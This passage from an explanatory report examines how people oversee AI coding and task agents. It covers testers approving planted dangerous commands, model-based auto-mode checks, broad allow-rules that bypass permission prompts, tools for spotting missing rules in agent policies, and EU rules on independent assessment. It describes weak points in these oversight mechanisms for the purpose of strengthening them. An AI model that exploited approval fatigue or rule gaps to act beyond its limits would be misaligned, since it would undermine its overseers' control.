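A high approval rate could mean that most commands are safe. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

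Auto mode, in which a model judges each command, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the figures to support making auto mode the default, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

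People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A drafted policy is like a plan in that the user sees it once, before work starts. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, and if a policy appeared before every small task, users could start approving it out of habit. The same could happen with Trident's approval requests, since most are for actions the task needs.

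Users also write loose rules to avoid permission prompts. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice to allowing every command. Auto mode ignores such broad rules because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the model that checks them.

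### How to find a rule that isn't there

A reviewer can catch a wrong rule by comparing it with the request, but to notice a missing rule, the reviewer has to think of the hazard independently. Suppose a robot's list forbids carrying water over the laptop and the power strip but omits the toaster. Both entries are correct, so a reviewer who checks them one by one will find no fault.

Using the system also reveals overly strict rules more readily than overly permissive ones. When CSAgent blocks an action, it prompts the user, and if the user says the action was fine, the developers learn that a rule may be too strict. When it wrongly permits an action, the developers learn of it only if the user notices and reports it. CSAgent also has its model label each function as harmless, conditional or dangerous, and writes rules only for the conditional ones. If the model labelled a risky function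 harmless, that label would be the only sign of the mistake.

Review tools can make omissions easier to see by showing what a rule allows. For the refund rule, they might show the following:

| Aid | What the reviewer would see |
|---|---|
| Example scenario | The agent refunds $499 to the same customer twenty times in an hour |
| Translation back into English | "refund-agent may issue any refund below $500" |
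| List of what the rule permits | Any customer, any order, any number of refunds, each up to $499.99 |

The scenario makes the missing limit hardest to overlook, but only if the software picks the right scenario. A single $20 refund also obeys the rule and would reassure the reviewer, much as the winning paths did in the experiment. Hurley and colleagues therefore suggest generating edge cases automatically, by looking for behaviour that only just satisfies the rules. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates examples from a formula so that whoever wrote the formula can see where it differs from what they meant. The researchers found it useful for their own formulas about dangerous traffic situations, even though they had backgrounds in logic.

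Translating the rule back into English has weaker support, since English did not improve accuracy in the experiment by Siu and colleagues. Hurley and colleagues left English translations out of their experiment because earlier studies had found that people reading logical rules in ordinary language fall back on everyday habits of reasoning. Designers who do use a translation should have it generated from the finished rule alone, because a model that also sees the original request may describe what the rule was supposed to do instead of what it does, as in Conseca's email example.

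A reviewer can check a list of permissions for a tool with a few arguments, but the list would be far too long for a robot arm that can move in countless ways. A picture of the arm holding water over a toaster would probably help the reviewer more.

Siu and colleagues also suggest that software could show several specifications and ask which is right, because asking whether a single one is valid invites a "yes". *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) tested a similar idea with 18 computer science students, who had to tell a system which program they wanted. They answered more accurately when they chose among options described in words than when they worked from examples of inputs and outputs, by 52% on one kind of image task and 60% on another. The study was about ordinary programs. Choosing also can't help if every option omits the same rule.

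### When the law requires an outside check

From 20 January 2027, review by the manufacturer's own staff won't be enough for some machines sold in the European Union. The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, will require an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The requirement applies to safety components and to machinery with such systems built in.

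It is unclear whether this covers a language model that writes new constraints but never changes its own weights. If it does, the notified body would assess the design or the manufacturer's quality system, not each constraint the model later writes in a customer's kitchen. The regulation also requires that self-evolving control systems not take a machine beyond its defined task and movement space. One way to meet that requirement would be for people to set a limit before sale that the model can't widen. An agent that only handles email and payments isn't machinery, so the regulation doesn't apply to it.
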